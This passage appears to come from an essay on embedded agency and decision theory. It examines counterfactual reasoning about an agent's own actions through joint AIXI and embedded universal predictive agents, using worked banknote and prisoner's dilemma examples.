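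Fernandes does not offer the proposal for all counterfactuals, and she separates reasoning about evidence from reasoning about control. These limits matter for choice. Clare's absence would be a sign of a mishap, but Clare can't cause a mishap by staying at home. In Newcomb's problem, rewinding to a time before the prediction links one-boxing to a full box, but whether an agent should act on that link remains open.

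### From physical to logical necessity

These theories were designed for physically impossible choices, while the agent in *Embedded Agency* faces a logically impossible one. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

Gallow's account is among those that don't extend to a program reasoning about its own output. He can put the woman's bet and the beginning of the universe into one model because they could vary freely if the laws were different, but a program and its output cannot vary freely under any laws. "This program, which outputs 5, outputs 10" is impossible even without a third variable in the model. The account would work for "the machine in this position outputs 10", but a different program could make that true, and an agent inside the universe would still have to decide what counts as its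 position.

Fernandes's proposal has a similar difficulty. The machine might at one time have taken the $10, but this program could never have output 10, just as 91 could never have been prime. The nearest equivalent to that earlier time is an earlier state of the reasoner, such as the prices in a logical inductor before its prover had worked out the agent's choice. But those prices reflect ignorance rather than chances in the world, and an ignorant market may have valued the $10 badly.

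An agent's doubt about its own action carries over more easily, because the agent can be uncertain what its program outputs, at least until it finds a proof. Refusing to hold probabilities applies to either kind of necessity, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs and holds no probabilities. That agent would need a rule against using proofs about its own output, which is close to replacing its output by hand.

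### Formal agents that model themselves

Two papers from 2025 exactly define learners that predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter) modifies AIXI, the ideal learner that treats its actions as free inputs. The modified learner, "joint AIXI", predicts a single sequence in which its actions alternate with its observations and rewards. Like AIXI, it gives shorter programs more weight, but it values an action by conditioning on it. This never requires dividing by zero, because its mixture of programs gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability.

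Conditioning on an action gives more weight to the programs that predicted it, so the value of a surprising action comes largely from worlds where the agent was likely to take it. This is how the cosmic ray distorted the value of the $10.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail on a simple task in which the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. The original AIXI's predictions never go far wrong on this task, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so it cannot count on predicting them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities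 to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents whose hypotheses are "universes", each of which covers both the agent's behaviour and the world's responses. From its mixture of universes, the agent derives a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts what follows each action. If the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, both models almost surely converge on the truth about the history as it unfolds. A deterministic agent that meets this condition therefore becomes ever more certain of its next action, and fully certain in the limit.

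At any finite time, the agent can still condition on every action, provided that its mixture has what Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that no history has probability zero. One completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough. An invented mixture for the banknotes shows what follows:

```
weight     the agent                 the payoff
0.989      always takes the $5       $5
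0.010      tosses a coin             $0, $1, $5 or $10 at random
0.001      tosses a coin             the note's face value
```

Only the last two universes allow the agent to take the $10. The random universe has ten times the weight of the face-value one, so the $10 note is worth (10 × 4 + 1 × 10)/11, or about $4.55. The agent therefore takes the $5 and receives $5. That payoff had probability 1 in the face-value universe and 1/4 in the random one, so the ratio of their weights falls to 2.5 to 1 and the $10 note is now worth about $5.71. In the second round the agent takes the $10, although its self-model gave this a probability of less than one in a thousand. It can do so because it follows the milder version of Levi and Spohn's rule, choosing with only its environment model.

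The result depends on the third universe. Without it, the agent would value the $10 note at $4 in every round. The random universe alone would set that value, even after ten rounds, when its weight would be about one in a hundred billion. If the $10 note paid nothing in the third universe, the agent would value the note at less and less and never take it. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar trap for learners without a self-model.

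In the limit, the self-model may reach certainty. The probability of the untaken action is then exactly zero, which leaves its value undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define this value through a series of models that each leave some doubt and that converge on the certain one. In their example, an agent plays a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 3. Both players are certain to cooperate. If the small remaining probability in each model is on "both defect", defecting would earn 1, and cooperating is the better choice. If it is instead on "I defect and the other cooperates", defecting would earn 3. Both series converge on the same certainty, so the certainty alone does not determine the value of defecting.

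When the agents share all their knowledge, Meulemans and colleagues resolve this by adding an external probability distribution that describes how the agents' policies depend on one another, perhaps because they share genes or because a designer trained them together. The agent uses the true probabilities for actions it might take and the added distribution for the rest. They acknowledge that evaluating counterfactuals requires assumptions, and they make this one an explicit part of the definition.

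In another example, such an agent gives a good value to an action it has never taken. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each initially gives this probability *c*. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents defect until *m*/(1 + *m*) drops below *c*, and cooperate from then on.

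Suppose *c* is 0.1, and *m* starts at 1 and halves each round until it reaches a floor of 0.05. After three rounds, *m* is 0.125 and the threshold is 0.111, which is still above *c*, so both agents defect. After four, *m* is 0.0625 and the threshold is 0.059, so they cooperate from the fifth round. Neither has seen anyone cooperate before then, but each has seen the other match its own action four times. This makes it more likely that they are copies, and a copy would cooperate too. If *c* were 0.04, the threshold would never fall below it, and they would defect forever.

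### What would settle the question

A learner would show that self-knowledge and sensible choice are compatible if it predicted its own actions accurately, still valued its alternatives sensibly, and did so for a reason someone could state. None of the agents above meets all three conditions. The face-value learner values every note correctly but has no model of itself. The agent in *Embedded Agency* can prove what it will do but assigns the $10 a false value. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues come closest, but their values for untaken actions depend on the weights a designer gives to universes, and in the plain banknote problem a different choice of weights leaves the agent with the $5.

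An experimenter could check the values in the plain problem. Once the learner's self-predictions are almost always right, she would read off the value it assigns to the note it doesn't take, then run a second copy with only its output changed by hand, so that it takes that note. The value should match what the second copy receives. Raising the payoff of the untaken note to a million dollars should change the learner's choice, though it doesn't change the choice of the agent with the false proof. Recording a feature in different units should change nothing.

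In Newcomb's problem, the result again depends on whether the predictor sees the changed copy or the original. The experimenter can run both versions, but she cannot learn from the results which payoff the learner should have considered.
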